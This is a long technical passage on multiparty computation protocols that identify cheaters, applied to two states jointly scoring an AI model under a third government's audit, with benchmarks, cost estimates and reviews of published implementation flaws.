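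Cleve's theorem still applies to the last step. State B can see State A's share of the mask and then withhold its own, so that only State B learns the score, but it would be identified as the cheater.

The tags also have a weakness that the commitment-based protocol does not have. They are convincing only if at least one party keeps its part of the key α to itself. Two states that cheat together know both parts from the beginning, so they can falsify any share and correct its tag without the third government noticing. Commitments with independently chosen parameters bind their makers even if all of them collude, so a third government that suspected joint deception would have to ask for the slower 2022 protocol.

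### Fewer rounds for Boolean circuits

In all the protocols above, the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation, because the parties must open values before they can start the next layer of multiplications. This makes a computation with many layers, such as a large neural network, slow when the parties are in distant countries. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with garbled circuits. The parties write the computation as a circuit of logic gates and jointly encrypt every gate's table in advance. Each wire has two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and one key from each of a gate's input wires unlocks only the correct key on its output wire. Once the parties have the keys for their inputs, each can evaluate the whole circuit alone.

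The parties commit to the wire keys so that cheating can be traced. If the evaluation fails, they open some of these commitments, and the number they open does not depend on the size of the circuit. Because the commitments need to support only a limited number of openings, they can be built from efficient tools such as pseudorandom generators and error-correcting codes. With a bulletin board, any outsider can confirm the result or identify a cheater.

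Baum and colleagues count each broadcast as one round, although simulating it over private channels takes more than one. Arithmetic is the greater obstacle to evaluating a model, because a neural network consists mostly of multiplications. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand AND gates, whereas SPDZ uses a single triple.

### Adding a third party to finish the run

None of these protocols gives an honest state the score after the other state aborts. To make that possible, the states have to involve a third party and trust it in some way.

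The mildest addition is another computing party. SPDZ's online phase can be modified to be fair whenever fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, while keeping its usual guarantees if more of them are. With only two parties, this fairness doesn't tolerate any cheaters. Adding a third government as a full participant raises the limit to one, so State B could no longer, on its own, learn the score and withhold it from State A. The two states would have to trust the third government not to help a cheater, but they would not have to trust it with their secrets, because the inputs stay private as long as one party is honest. If the third government conspired with State B, State A might not get the score, but its weights would stay private.

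Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, go further by letting the run continue after a cheater is caught. They start from the lattice commitments of 2022, with additive sharing, and add a semi-honest third party, which follows the protocol but may try to learn private information from what it sees. A client splits its input into shares for n servers. It also encrypts each share under a separate key and gives every server all the ciphertexts. The third party gets the decryption keys and the commitments.

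During the computation, the servers update the encrypted shares along with their own, so every server always has a current encrypted copy of everyone's share. If a server cheats, another accuses it, and the third party checks the accusation against the commitment. If the accusation is true, the third party broadcasts the cheater's key. The remaining servers decrypt the cheater's current share, one of them adds it to its own, and they carry on without a restart. They also send the decrypted share to the third party, which uses the commitment to catch anyone who misreports it. The protocol is also fair, because a server gains nothing by refusing to open its share of the output, which the third party and any honest server can recover together.

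Together with any one server, the third party can decrypt all the shares and read every input, whereas in SPDZ all the servers would have to collude to read the inputs. Wang and colleagues intend the third party to hold the keys but not the ciphertexts, so that it can't read the inputs alone. However, their listing of the protocol has the client broadcast the ciphertexts, and a third party that received the broadcast could decrypt them without a server's help. To prevent this, the client would have to send the ciphertexts to the servers privately.

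The client must also be honest, because it creates the keys and commitments and supplies the inputs, which in the machine-learning example include the data and the model's weights. Two rival states have no such client, since each would be the client for its own secret and would suspect the other of preparing false ciphertexts.

The protocol can finish only if at most n − 2 servers cheat. Each time the third party releases a key, the remaining servers learn one more share. After n − 1 releases, the last server would have every share and could rebuild the input. Wang and colleagues therefore stop the run at that point and fall back on security with abort. The simulator in their security argument stops one cheater earlier, when n − 2 have been caught, which with three servers would be at the first cheater. The argument as printed therefore does not cover the case of exactly n − 2 cheaters, which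 their stated limit allows.

With two servers, n − 2 is zero. If State A cheated and the third party released its key, State B would hold both shares of State A's weights. To use this design, the states would need to add at least one more server, in addition to the third party that holds the keys.

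## Measured cost compared with SPDZ

For programs made up mostly of multiplications, protocols that let an outsider identify the cheater have taken about 2 to 63 times as long as SPDZ in the online phase. Much of that range comes from differences in the networks, batch sizes and versions of SPDZ used in the tests. The tests also ran programs far smaller than a modern language model, so the running time of a model evaluation between two states can still only be estimated.

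### A small neural network on three servers

Rivinius and colleagues published the first benchmark of a SPDZ-like protocol with publicly identifiable abort in 2022, together with their lattice-based protocol. Their test program was "network A", a small neural network from earlier work on private machine learning. It has 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and 10 outputs. Its three layers have 784 × 128, 128 × 128 and 128 × 10 weights, and it squares 128 numbers after each of the first two layers. One evaluation therefore takes 118,016 multiplications by weights and 256 squarings, for a total of 118,272.

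Rivinius and colleagues ran the protocol with three parties and a 128-bit prime. All three parties ran on one server, with software simulating a connection of 1 gigabit per second and delays of up to 100 milliseconds. One lattice commitment can hold 32,768 values, so the parties evaluated the network on 32,768 inputs at once, and Rivinius and colleagues divided the total time by that number to get an amortized time. For a fair comparison, they wrote their own implementations of SPDZ and of the 2017 protocol by Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, which uses Pedersen commitments.

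With no network delay, the online phase of the 2022 protocol took 20 times as long as that of SPDZ. With a delay of 100 milliseconds it took 11 times as long, because the delay adds waiting time to both protocols. The next table gives the data for each party. (A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.)

| | SPDZ | 2017 protocol | 2022 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, per multiplication | 256 bits | 1,008 bits | 1,240 bits |
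| Online, per evaluation | 3.61 MiB | 14.21 MiB | 17.48 MiB |
| Offline, per evaluation | 897 MiB | 3.48 GiB | 2.58 GiB |

Each multiplication opens two 128-bit numbers, which accounts for SPDZ's 256 bits. The other two protocols also send the random numbers that open the commitments. All three protocols send nearly all their data in the offline phase. SPDZ sends about 250 times as much data offline as online.

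In their benchmark, Rivinius and colleagues counted SPDZ's MAC checks and the sacrificing of triples as taking no time, which makes SPDZ look faster than it is. They used ordinary broadcast channels instead of a bulletin board, which probably helps the accountable protocols, since those depend on the board. They left out the input phase for every protocol. For the offline phase, they timed individual steps and extrapolated to the full number of triples, then checked that this gave results similar to earlier measurements of SPDZ with MP-SPDZ.

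The 2022 protocol also protected the inputs less strongly than SPDZ. As tested, it let any two of the three parties rebuild a secret, whereas in SPDZ all three would have to collude. Two states would need SPDZ's stricter setting. On the other hand, Rivinius and colleagues chose commitments large enough for ResNet152, an image-recognition network with far more layers than network A, so a version tuned to network A would be somewhat more efficient.

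Avoiding trapdoor commitments reduces communication from 4,504 to 1,240 bits per multiplication. In initial tests, a version with trapdoors was about four times slower. The output proofs that make it possible to avoid trapdoors take less than 0.02% of the online time.

### Tags in place of commitments

In Rivinius's tests of the 2025 protocol, which checks shares with tags under one hidden key, online multiplication took 4.21 times as long as in SPDZ on a local network and 2.35 times as long on a wide-area network. These factors are much lower than those of the 2022 protocol, as one would expect when a tag replaces a lattice commitment. However, the two protocols were tested with different programs and set-ups, so dividing 20 by 4.21 would not give the speed-up from one to the other.

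A second test covered secure aggregation, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own private data and servers add up the resulting model updates. The 2025 protocol's online phase took 17% less time than SPDZ's on the local network and 18% more on the wide-area network. Adding shares requires no messages, so the result depends mainly on how clients enter inputs and receive outputs, which the 2025 protocol handles more efficiently. Its offline phase took 2.3 times as long as SPDZ's on both networks. Evaluating a model consists mostly of multiplications, so the first test is more relevant to the two states.

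Rivinius also timed the checks that an outsider would make after the parties publish their keys:

| Time per check | Laptop | Node of a computing cluster | Titan RTX graphics processor | A100 graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag from the online phase | 20.83 ns | 1.05 ns | 0.44 ns | 0.19 ns |
| Ciphertext from the offline phase | 1,309.29 ns | 211.44 ns | 106.55 ns | 18.37 ns |

Checking a ciphertext takes about 60 to 240 times as long as checking a tag, depending on the machine, so the third government would spend most of its time on the offline phase. It cannot skip that phase because doing so would remove the guard against framing.

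### Why a second test gave a worse result

Wang and colleagues ran network A again in 2025, on machines with 16 virtual processors each. They used three servers and the semi-honest third party that their protocol requires. One evaluation took about 0.0036 seconds with SPDZ, 0.135 seconds with the 2022 protocol and 0.227 seconds with their own. Their protocol took about 63 times as long as SPDZ (they round this to 65) and about 1.7 times as long as the 2022 protocol it builds on.

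In this test, the 2022 protocol took 38 times as long as SPDZ, nearly twice the highest factor that its designers, Rivinius and colleagues, had measured. The most likely reason is that SPDZ itself ran much faster here. They limited their network to 1 gigabit per second, and sending SPDZ's 3.61 MiB at that speed takes 0.03 seconds. Wang and colleagues' whole SPDZ run took about an eighth of that time, so it must have had a faster connection or sent less data. A fast connection helps SPDZ more than it helps the 2022 protocol, which has heavier arithmetic to do. On a slow connection, the factor moves towards the ratio of the two protocols' data volumes, which is about 5.

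The baselines also came from different software. Wang and colleagues used LowGear, an optimised version of SPDZ, while Rivinius and colleagues used their own code for every protocol. Wang and colleagues amortised the times for the two lattice protocols but not for SPDZ. Running SPDZ in large batches would probably have lowered its time and raised both factors further.

The wait for a result can also be much longer than the amortized time. If Wang and colleagues filled all 32,768 places in each commitment, the whole batch took about 74 minutes at 0.135 seconds per evaluation.

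They also tested logistic regression, a simple method for sorting items into two classes, on four measurements for each of 100 iris flowers and 30 measurements for each of 569 breast tumours. The servers computed only a weighted sum of the measurements, which takes four or 30 multiplications, and the client did the rest. The predictions were as accurate as without MPC, at 100% for the flowers and 88.33% for the tumours. With all the servers at one cloud provider, the ordinary SPDZ-style protocols took 0.0026 to 0.0029 seconds for a flower and 0.0047 to 0.0051 seconds for a tumour. The lattice protocol took 0.0143 and 0.0771 seconds, about 5 and 16 times as long.

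When the servers were in Virginia, California and Ohio, the order reversed. The ordinary protocols took about 0.42 seconds for a tumour, and the lattice protocol took 0.11 seconds. This doesn't mean the lattice protocol is faster over long distances, because its time is averaged over a large batch, which spreads the network delay across many predictions. The other protocols were timed on a single run, in which they waited for every message.

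### The cost of an honest run and the cost of finding a culprit

In the table below, a value of 1 means the same cost as SPDZ. The last row gives the estimate by Cohen and colleagues, relative to MASCOT.

| Protocol and test | Online time | Data | When someone cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, network A | Below the 2022 protocol | 3.9 online, 4.0 offline | About 86 seconds per evaluation |
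| Rivinius and colleagues, network A | 11 to 20 | 4.8 online, 2.9 offline | About the same as an honest run |
| The same protocol, tested by Wang and colleagues | 38 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, network A | 63 | – | 0.211 seconds instead of 0.227 |
| Rivinius, multiplication | 2.4 to 4.2 | – | – |
| Rivinius, secure aggregation | 0.8 to 1.2 (offline 2.3) | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, by formula | – | 1.5 offline, and 3 more rounds | 2 offline, and 6 more rounds |

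The 2017 protocol has little overhead when nobody cheats, because the parties check the commitments only if something goes wrong. Finding the cheater then requires many slow operations on Pedersen commitments, which raised the online time in the 2022 benchmark from at most a few seconds to about 86 seconds. If the remaining parties want to restart, they also have to repeat the offline phase, at 3.48 GiB per party for each evaluation of network A. In the 2022 protocol, the parties check every commitment as they go, so an honest run has more overhead but cheating adds almost none.

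Wang and colleagues' run with a cheater was slightly faster than their honest run. The other two servers took 0.096 seconds to recover the cheater's share, but afterwards only those two had to exchange messages, and the whole evaluation took 0.211 seconds. Two states would not get this saving, since one state cannot continue alone.

Two states would probably do better to run the search only after a failure, because they might never need it, whereas the overhead of the honest protocol recurs in every evaluation. A diplomatic dispute also lasts long enough for a slow check. The third government could take a week over it, provided that the bulletin board still held everything the parties had posted. The 2025 protocol comes closest to this arrangement because its honest runs have low overhead, but its tags are not convincing evidence for a third government that suspects both states of colluding.

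### What the benchmarks leave out

Both tests of network A used three servers, so neither measured the cost for two parties. Two parties should need less offline data, because the volume per party grows with the size of the group. Neither test ran between two countries over a bulletin board that an independent body maintains. The board could become a bottleneck, because in the 2022 protocol the parties post all their messages there, about 7.8 GiB from three parties for a single evaluation of network A. The third government would have to download all of it to check the run.

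The attacks in these tests were also mild. A real saboteur could choose when to cheat and what kind of false message to send to waste as much of the other parties' work as possible, for instance by cheating in the last step of a week-long run.

Several protocols, including both from 2024, have cost formulas but no measurements. Li and colleagues report the lowest total communication of any protocol for their setting, but that result is for the version of their protocol that does not identify cheaters. Cohen and colleagues judged that neither the 2014 compiler nor the 2020 protocol based on garbled circuits yielded an efficient, implementable protocol.

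The offline phase may become more efficient. *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (Baum and Zok, 2026) replaces the lattice encryption in the offline phase of auditable SPDZ with any method based on oblivious linear evaluation. Its commitments need only a hash function, modelled as a random oracle, whereas earlier ones relied on public-key cryptography. An auditor can confirm the result even if all the parties are corrupt, but the third government would also need to know who caused a run to fail.

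*SoK* (2025), a survey that measured families of general-purpose MPC protocols under uniform conditions, recommends standard benchmark suites to make comparisons easier.

### Private inference on language models

Research on running language models under encryption or MPC has advanced quickly, but mostly under weaker assumptions than two rival states could accept. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026. Most of the evidence comes from two-party systems that assume semi-honest parties and run models about the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, while the largest production models have more than a trillion.

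*SecMoE* (2026) describes the same gap. Two-party schemes mostly use BERT and GPT-2, which are adequate for early tests but much smaller than the models people use in practice. SecMoE itself is a two-party system for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Work on malicious security has focused on other kinds of network. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and adds a helper party. It cites MD-ML, a 2024 machine learning system with malicious security and a dishonest majority, the same setting as SPDZ. None of the benchmarks described here runs a large language model in that setting, with or without identifiable abort.

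The parties can run much larger models if they give up some secrecy. *Maverick* (2026) lets a client outsource a language model's matrix arithmetic to a server and check the answers. With checking alone, a laptop could use a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics processor could use it at 24 to 33. Maverick can also hide the client's input, and in a data centre it then generates tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC, another recent system. State B could hide its questions this way, but State A also needs to protect its weights.

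Published speeds for private inference are hard to compare with each other, let alone with the figures for SPDZ. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable results. Some authors leave out the offline phase, some measure on a local network although their systems are meant for the internet, and some protect only the input. Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only cause of the headline speed-up.

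### An estimate for one token

The figures for network A allow a rough estimate of how much data each party would send to run a language model. A model with 7 billion weights uses each of them about once per token, so it performs about 7 billion multiplications per token. For each token, a party would send 224 GB in SPDZ, at 256 bits per multiplication, and about 1.1 TB in the 2022 protocol, at 1,240 bits. Sending that data over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take half an hour with SPDZ and 2.4 hours with the 2022 protocol.

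A test with 1,000 questions might involve half a million tokens, at 500 for each question and its answer. Each party in SPDZ would then send 112 million GB, which would take 28 years over the same connection.

The offline phase would require more communication. In the 2022 benchmark, each party sent about 8 kilobytes per multiplication to prepare SPDZ's triples and about 23 kilobytes for the accountable protocol. At 7 billion multiplications per token, each party would send about 56 TB with SPDZ and 164 TB with the accountable protocol. These figures are for three parties, so two would need somewhat less.

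These figures are upper bounds for the multiplications by weights, because they assume that the parties use a separate triple for each one. They leave out the other steps of a transformer, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. Das and colleagues point out that these other steps are the most demanding ones under MPC. Matrix arithmetic takes most of the time on an ordinary computer, but the other steps need many rounds of messages when the numbers are secret.

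### Opening the weights only once

The parties can avoid most of this traffic by preparing triples for whole matrices. Suppose they want to multiply a secret matrix of weights W by a secret list of inputs x. In the offline phase, they prepare shares of a random matrix A, a random list b and the product C = Ab. Online, they open E = W − A and d = x − b and compute

Wx = C + Ad + Eb + Ed.

Matrix triples work the same way as triples for single numbers. The saving comes from opening fewer numbers. The first layer of network A has 100,352 weights and 784 inputs. With ordinary triples, the parties open two numbers for each multiplication, or 200,704 in all. With a matrix triple, they open each weight and each input once, or 101,136 numbers in all.

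The parties save more on the next input. Because the weights stay the same, they can keep A and the opened matrix E and prepare only a new b and a new C. They then open just 784 numbers for the whole layer. The usual rule against using a mask twice does not apply because A masks the same matrix W both times, so the difference between the two secrets is zero.

Suppose the 7 billion weights form 200 square matrices with about 5,900 rows and columns each. The parties open all the weights once, which requires each party to send 112 GB in SPDZ. After that, they open 5,900 numbers per matrix for every token, or 1.18 million per token across all the matrices.

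| SPDZ, data sent by each party | Ordinary triples | Matrix triples |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | – | 112 GB |
| Each token | 224 GB | 19 MB |
| Test of half a million tokens | 112 million GB | About 9,600 GB |
| Time at 1 gigabit per second | 28 years | 21 hours |

If opening a number in the 2022 protocol still took 620 bits, half of the 1,240 bits for a multiplication, each party would send about 540 GB at the start and 91 MB per token, and the test would take a little over four days. This estimate assumes full commitments. If each of a commitment's 32,768 places held one question, a test of 1,000 questions would fill only 3% of them and require about 33 times as much data per question. The states would have to use more questions or find another way to fill the places.

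Matrix triples reduce online traffic, but for every token, each party must still multiply its shares by billions of numbers and update the MACs or commitments. The parties must also prepare a new product C for each matrix and token, in a way that exposes anyone who falsifies it. Rivinius and colleagues cite a 2020 method for matrix multiplication with malicious security, but their benchmark counts one triple per multiplication, so the overhead of accountable matrix triples is unknown.

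Das and colleagues' projection for larger models provides a check on the estimate. They expect current methods to take minutes to hours of computing time per token on a model with about 70 billion parameters, with gigabytes of data while it runs and terabytes for a one-time setup. With ten times as many weights, the 19 MB per token would grow to at most 190 MB, so the other steps of the transformer probably account for most of those gigabytes. Even at one minute per token, half a million tokens would take nearly a year on one set of machines. The projection is based mainly on systems that assume semi-honest parties, so protecting against a malicious state and producing a record that could identify it would add to these figures.

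## Flaws found in working code, and experience from deployed systems

A protocol identifies the cheating party correctly only if the software follows it. Researchers have found flaws in MPC software that let a cheater forge tags, read other parties' secrets or impersonate the one party that must be honest. Deployed systems that identify cheaters run much smaller computations than evaluating a model, mainly to produce digital signatures.

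### Overlapping checks that leak the MAC key

Kyster and colleagues examined MP-SPDZ, SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO, three open-source implementations of SPDZ. Two of them leaked the MAC key when a program ran several computations at once, and all three had other flaws. Kyster and colleagues found no open-source MPC code that was ready for production use.

The earlier MAC check example shows how such a leak can happen. Party 3 opened 19 instead of 18, and parties 1 and 2 then had check values of 23 and 66. Suppose party 3 waits to see those values before opening its own. It adds its own value, 90, to them, gets 78 and concludes that α is 23. Parties 1 and 2 are still waiting for the third value and don't yet know that anything is wrong.

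In a single-threaded program, party 3 gains little because the run is about to end. But many programs run parallel threads under the same key, so party 3 can let one thread fail in order to cheat in another. In the second thread, it opens a share that is too large by 1, adds α to its check value before committing to it, and passes the check. The other parties accept a false result, possibly before the first thread has reported its failure. According to Kyster and colleagues, their attack can falsify outputs and in some cases expose inputs.

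The developers of MP-SPDZ responded by coordinating the checks among threads. Their list of security fixes also records simpler mistakes:

- A missing line of initialisation set every share of the MAC key to zero in computations on bits. If α is zero, every MAC is zero too, and the check passes whatever the parties open.
- Malicious parties could use different MAC keys in different threads or runs, because the software repeated part of the key set-up each time. It now does this once for each key and stores the result.
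- The default security setting was too low for zero-knowledge proofs that a party prepares alone. A chance of one in a trillion is safe if a cheater gets one attempt in front of the others, but a cheater working alone can make as many attempts as its computers allow.
- One party could send data that overflowed a buffer, an area of memory, on another party's machine.
- Every 64th "random" bit was zero. The developers noticed only when this disrupted the starting values of machine-learning models.

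The weak proofs matter most for a third government, because proofs on a bulletin board are usually non-interactive.

Identifying cheaters also depends on keeping keys secret. In the 2025 protocol with one hidden key, a state that learned α early could open a false share with a matching tag, and the third government would confirm a false score and name nobody. A leaked signature key is worse, because whoever has it can sign false messages in an honest state's name. The code that assigns blame can also have faults. For example, the replay algorithm as printed would let one party frame another with an unsigned message. Tests in which everyone behaves honestly are unlikely to find such faults, because in many of these protocols this code runs only after a failure.

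### A late check that gives away a secret

*When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) describes attacks on Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, three protocols for four parties with at most one cheater. Unlike SPDZ, these protocols assume an honest majority. They detect cheating by having two parties compute each message. One sends the message, and the other sends its hash, a short fingerprint that the recipient checks against the message. To save communication, the parties wait until just before the output and send one combined hash for many messages.

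Delaying the hashes gives a cheater time to send an honest party a false number and see how that party responds. Suppose the parties in Trident compute c = ab and then e = cd, where d = 17 is a secret that party 1 wants to learn. (Trident's fourth party only helps with the preparation.) Trident hides d by adding three masks. If the masks are 40, 25 and 70, the masked value is 152, or 51 modulo 101. All three parties know the 51, but each knows only two of the masks, and party 1 does not know the 40.

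1. In the first multiplication, party 1 sends party 3 a number that is too large by 1. Party 3 cannot detect this until the hashes arrive.
2. In the second multiplication, party 2 sends party 1 the correct message, say 90. Party 3 works out the same message for its hash, but the false number shifts its result by exactly the missing mask, so it gets 50.
3. At the end, party 3 sends party 1 a hash based on 50. Party 1 tries 90, 89, 88 and so on until the hash matches at 50. The missing mask is therefore 40, and d is 51 − 40 − 25 − 70 = −84, which is 17 modulo 101.

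Party 3's own check then fails, so the honest parties know that someone cheated, but party 1 already has the secret. With 32-bit numbers, party 1 has to try at most about 4.3 billion values, which is feasible. Even if there are too many values to search, party 1 can test a guess about d. Brüggemann and Schneider ran such a test against the version of Fantastic Four in MP-SPDZ.

Trident's security proof covers a slower version of the protocol, in which each hash arrives right after its message. The paper's text describes delaying the hashes, but its formal specification omits the delay. Fantastic Four and Quad have the same weakness, and both cite the protocol SWIFT as the basis for their checks. SWIFT's multiplications seem to escape the attack because of the order in which the parties compare hashes, although its proof does not rely on that order. SWIFT's description of how parties enter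 their inputs is vague enough to allow a vulnerable version.

Timing can also make code differ from its proof. *Peeking Into the Future*, by Asharov, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), points out that proofs for synchronous networks require a party to wait until a round officially ends, even if all its messages have already arrived. Implementations often skip the wait, which can let an adversary see messages from the next round early. Two states would therefore need software that enforces their agreed deadlines by holding back early messages as well as recording late ones.

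### When the evidence points away from the cheater

One version of Fantastic Four is meant to finish the computation no matter what a single cheater does. If a message and its hash don't match, the parties conclude that the cheater is one of the two senders or the recipient who complained. The fourth party must then be honest, so the others give it their shares and it completes the computation alone.

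This conclusion can be wrong when hashes are delayed. An honest party that has received a false number will then send false messages, and its hashes will disagree with those of other honest parties. Brüggemann and Schneider describe cases in which both senders and the recipient are honest, and all three give all their secrets to the fourth party, which is the cheater.

The parties can prevent this by comparing hashes after every layer of multiplications, before anyone uses the results, but the overhead grows with the number of layers. Brüggemann and Schneider propose a repair with less overhead, in which the parties compare all the hashes inside a small secure computation that reveals only whether any comparison failed. The parties can't reveal the results one by one, because party 1 would learn from even a single result whether the missing mask was zero. For Trident, the joint comparison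 adds only three multiplications, however long the main computation is.

A single yes-or-no result protects the secret but does not identify the cheater. To do that, the parties would have to compare the hashes layer by layer after a failure. The cheater must have caused the first mismatch, but later ones may come from honest parties. This comparison would double the number of rounds in a run with a cheater, and Brüggemann and Schneider leave the formal proof to future work.

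The developers of the affected software were told of the flaws in January 2026, and by mid-March they had repaired the code or added warnings. MP-SPDZ now compares hashes after every round. Two other systems, HPMPC and Orq, adopted the joint comparison. HPMPC's maintainer also reported that HPMPC's version of Tetrad, a related protocol, was vulnerable because of small changes that did not contradict Tetrad's incomplete proof.

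The attack does not work between two states because it needs two honest parties who can work out the same message. The problem with blame is more general, and is why commit and replay looks for the first false message.

### Signing with a divided key

In threshold signing, several machines each hold a share of a private key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign, so an intruder who breaks into one machine cannot sign alone. Kondi and Ravi describe threshold signing for ECDSA, a common signature standard, as a widely deployed use of MPC. One company may run all the machines, and if signing fails, it may care more about identifying the compromised machine than about the lost signature.

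FROST, a protocol specified in the internet document RFC 9591, does this for Schnorr signatures, which have a simpler formula than ECDSA. If the finished signature is invalid, a coordinator can test each machine's contribution separately. A simplified example with the modulus 607 from the commitment example shows how:

| | What the machine knows | What everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Key share | 3 | 64³ = 527 |
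| Fresh random number | 2 | 64² = 454 |
| Challenge, derived from the message and public values | 5 | 5 |
| Signature share | 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 | 17 |

Anyone can compute 64¹⁷ and 454 × 527⁵ modulo 607, and both are 420. If the machine sends 18 instead of 17, the first number becomes 172, which doesn't match the second, so the machine's share is false. FROST uses two random numbers for each signature and gives the shares different weights, but the test has the same form. To convince an outsider, the coordinator would also have to prove that the machine sent 18, for example with a signature on the message.

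ECDSA is harder because its formula multiplies secrets together. Kondi and Ravi reduce it to generating a random key and performing two secure multiplications. As in the signing protocol of Cohen and colleagues, each party proves that its contribution matches its commitments. With an honest majority, the computation takes from 15 milliseconds for three parties to 480 for ten, excluding network delays, even when the parties have to identify a cheater. Earlier ECDSA protocols also identify cheaters with a dishonest majority, but they assume a broadcast channel.

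To identify machines that do not respond, some deployments send all messages through an outside messaging service and check its logs. For two states, such a service would serve as the bulletin board.

Two multiplications are very few compared with the 118,272 in the small network A, or about 7 billion for each token of a 7-billion-weight language model. Cheating is also easier to detect in signing because every key share has a public counterpart, like the 527 above, which fixes what the machine may send. Anyone can check the finished signature with the public key, whereas a test score of 58 looks as genuine as a score of 57. If a signing run fails, the machines can discard their random numbers and try again at once, while the states might lose days of computation.

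Such protocols do not cover flaws in networking software, which Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, blamed for a theft in November 2026. Chainflip divides its signing key among 150 machines called validators. White notes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that 100 of them must cooperate to sign, and that the key changes every three days. According to the company's account in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, an attacker registered a validator that never joined the active group but could still connect to the others. The attacker then used a memory flaw in a networking library to run code on them, copy the key shares, and take about $12.6 million with valid signatures that the network had never requested.

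Identifiable abort could not have identified the thief, because no signing run failed. An attacker with the same access to State A's machines could also copy the key State A uses to sign its protocol messages. The buffer overflows in MP-SPDZ are the same broad type of flaw as the one in that library. If a protocol identifies State A as the cheater, the real culprit may therefore be someone who broke into its computers, and State A could claim this whether or not it was true.

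### An RSA ceremony for a thousand participants

The Ethereum Foundation and its partners planned to use identifiable abort in a much larger group. They wanted to generate an RSA modulus, the product of two large primes, without anyone knowing the primes. Ethereum would have used the modulus in a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a long time even on fast computers, to produce random numbers that nobody could bias. Up to 1,024 people would take part, and the primes would stay secret if at least one of them was honest.

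*Diogenes* (Chen, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for this ceremony and reports tests with 2 to 4,000 parties. Each party picks random shares of p and q and encrypts its share of p. A central coordinator adds up the encrypted shares. Each party multiplies the encrypted total by its share of q, the coordinator adds up the results, and the parties jointly decrypt the sum to get N. They then test whether N has exactly two prime factors. Most candidates fail, so the parties process thousands at once.

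To identify cheaters, the parties use the 1987 method of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, but they leave the proofs until the end. With 1,000 parties and a 2,048-bit modulus, the protocol took less than 6 minutes without these protections and less than 25 minutes with them.

The coordinator makes this scale possible. An earlier slide presentation of *Diogenes* by Chen, Hazay and colleagues lists a coordinator with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory, while each participant needs only one core and 2 gigabytes. The coordinator holds no secrets, works only on public data and publishes the transcript so that others can check its calculations. In a live trial with about 25 people at a conference, the version without protection against cheaters succeeded, but the protected version did not finish. The slides include the need to test identifiable abort rigorously among their lessons.

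The Ethereum Foundation and its partners also commissioned a review. The first serious flaw could have let the coordinator and one colluding participant gain a back door to the delay function, CoinDesk reported.

*The Red Wedding* (David, Drake and colleagues, 2021) describes a second flaw, "DogByte", which came from combining two ways of reducing work. To reduce the number of proofs, the parties proved their work only for candidates that had passed every test. For rejected candidates, they revealed their random numbers so that everyone could repeat the calculation. They also packed many candidates into one ciphertext, which hid all of them with the same secret list of random numbers.

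Each rejected candidate therefore revealed information about the list that protected the others. If a ciphertext holds d candidates and k of them survive, the revealed numbers give 2(d − k) equations for the d unknown numbers in the list. An attacker can solve them if k is less than half of d. With eight candidates and two survivors, there are 12 equations for 8 unknowns. The attacker can then decrypt the survivors and learn p and q. According to CoinDesk, anyone who saw the transcript could have done this without taking part in the ceremony.

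Protocols that identify cheaters by opening random tapes run the same risk, so they need a fresh tape for every batch of triples. If the transcript is public, a mistake reveals the secret to everyone, including the outsiders who check the run.

Nine reviewers worked on *Diogenes* for four months, and its developers revised the paper four times, the code twice and the specification seven times. Zengo, the company that led the review, nevertheless judged the code high-quality and well documented. David and colleagues concluded that every optimisation needs its own security proof, which the delayed hashes in Trident also lacked.

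The ceremony never went into service. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation say that they gave up the RSA approach after the attack and switched to MinRoot, a delay function that does not need an RSA modulus. Cryptographers then found that massively parallel computing could speed up MinRoot, and the team stopped recommending delay functions for Ethereum.

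## A model evaluation between two states, and the sabotage it could attribute

If State A and State B ran their test on a protocol with a public record, a third government could attribute most kinds of sabotage without learning the weights or the questions. It could tell from the record who failed to post a message but not why, and it could not detect a false input. This run is hypothetical, and its outcomes follow from the protocols' guarantees.

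The states use the 2022 protocol by Rivinius and colleagues, in which each state commits to its shares on a bulletin board. They set the threshold so that neither can rebuild a secret alone. The more efficient 2025 protocol, which checks shares with tags computed with a hidden key, would give a different result at several points.

### Agreeing on the circuit, the code and the keys

MPC hides the inputs but not the function. The states must write the evaluation as a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications that both can read. The circuit for a language model shows the number of layers and the size of each matrix, so State A reveals the model's architecture before it enters any weights. State B reveals the number of questions and their maximum length. The circuit must also mark the answers, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and hard for essays.

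Both states check that the circuit outputs only the score. The score is the number of right answers out of 1,000, so it has 1,001 possible values and carries at most about 10 bits of information. State B could design its questions to learn about the weights, but one run would give it no more than those 10 bits. This limit would not apply if the circuit also returned the answers.

The board is public, so the third government would learn the score too. If the states don't want that, each can enter a random number along with its input, and the circuit adds that number to the state's copy of the result. Rivinius and colleagues mention this standard technique. If the score is 58 and State A's number is 71, the board shows 28 (modulo 101), and only State A can recover 58 from it.

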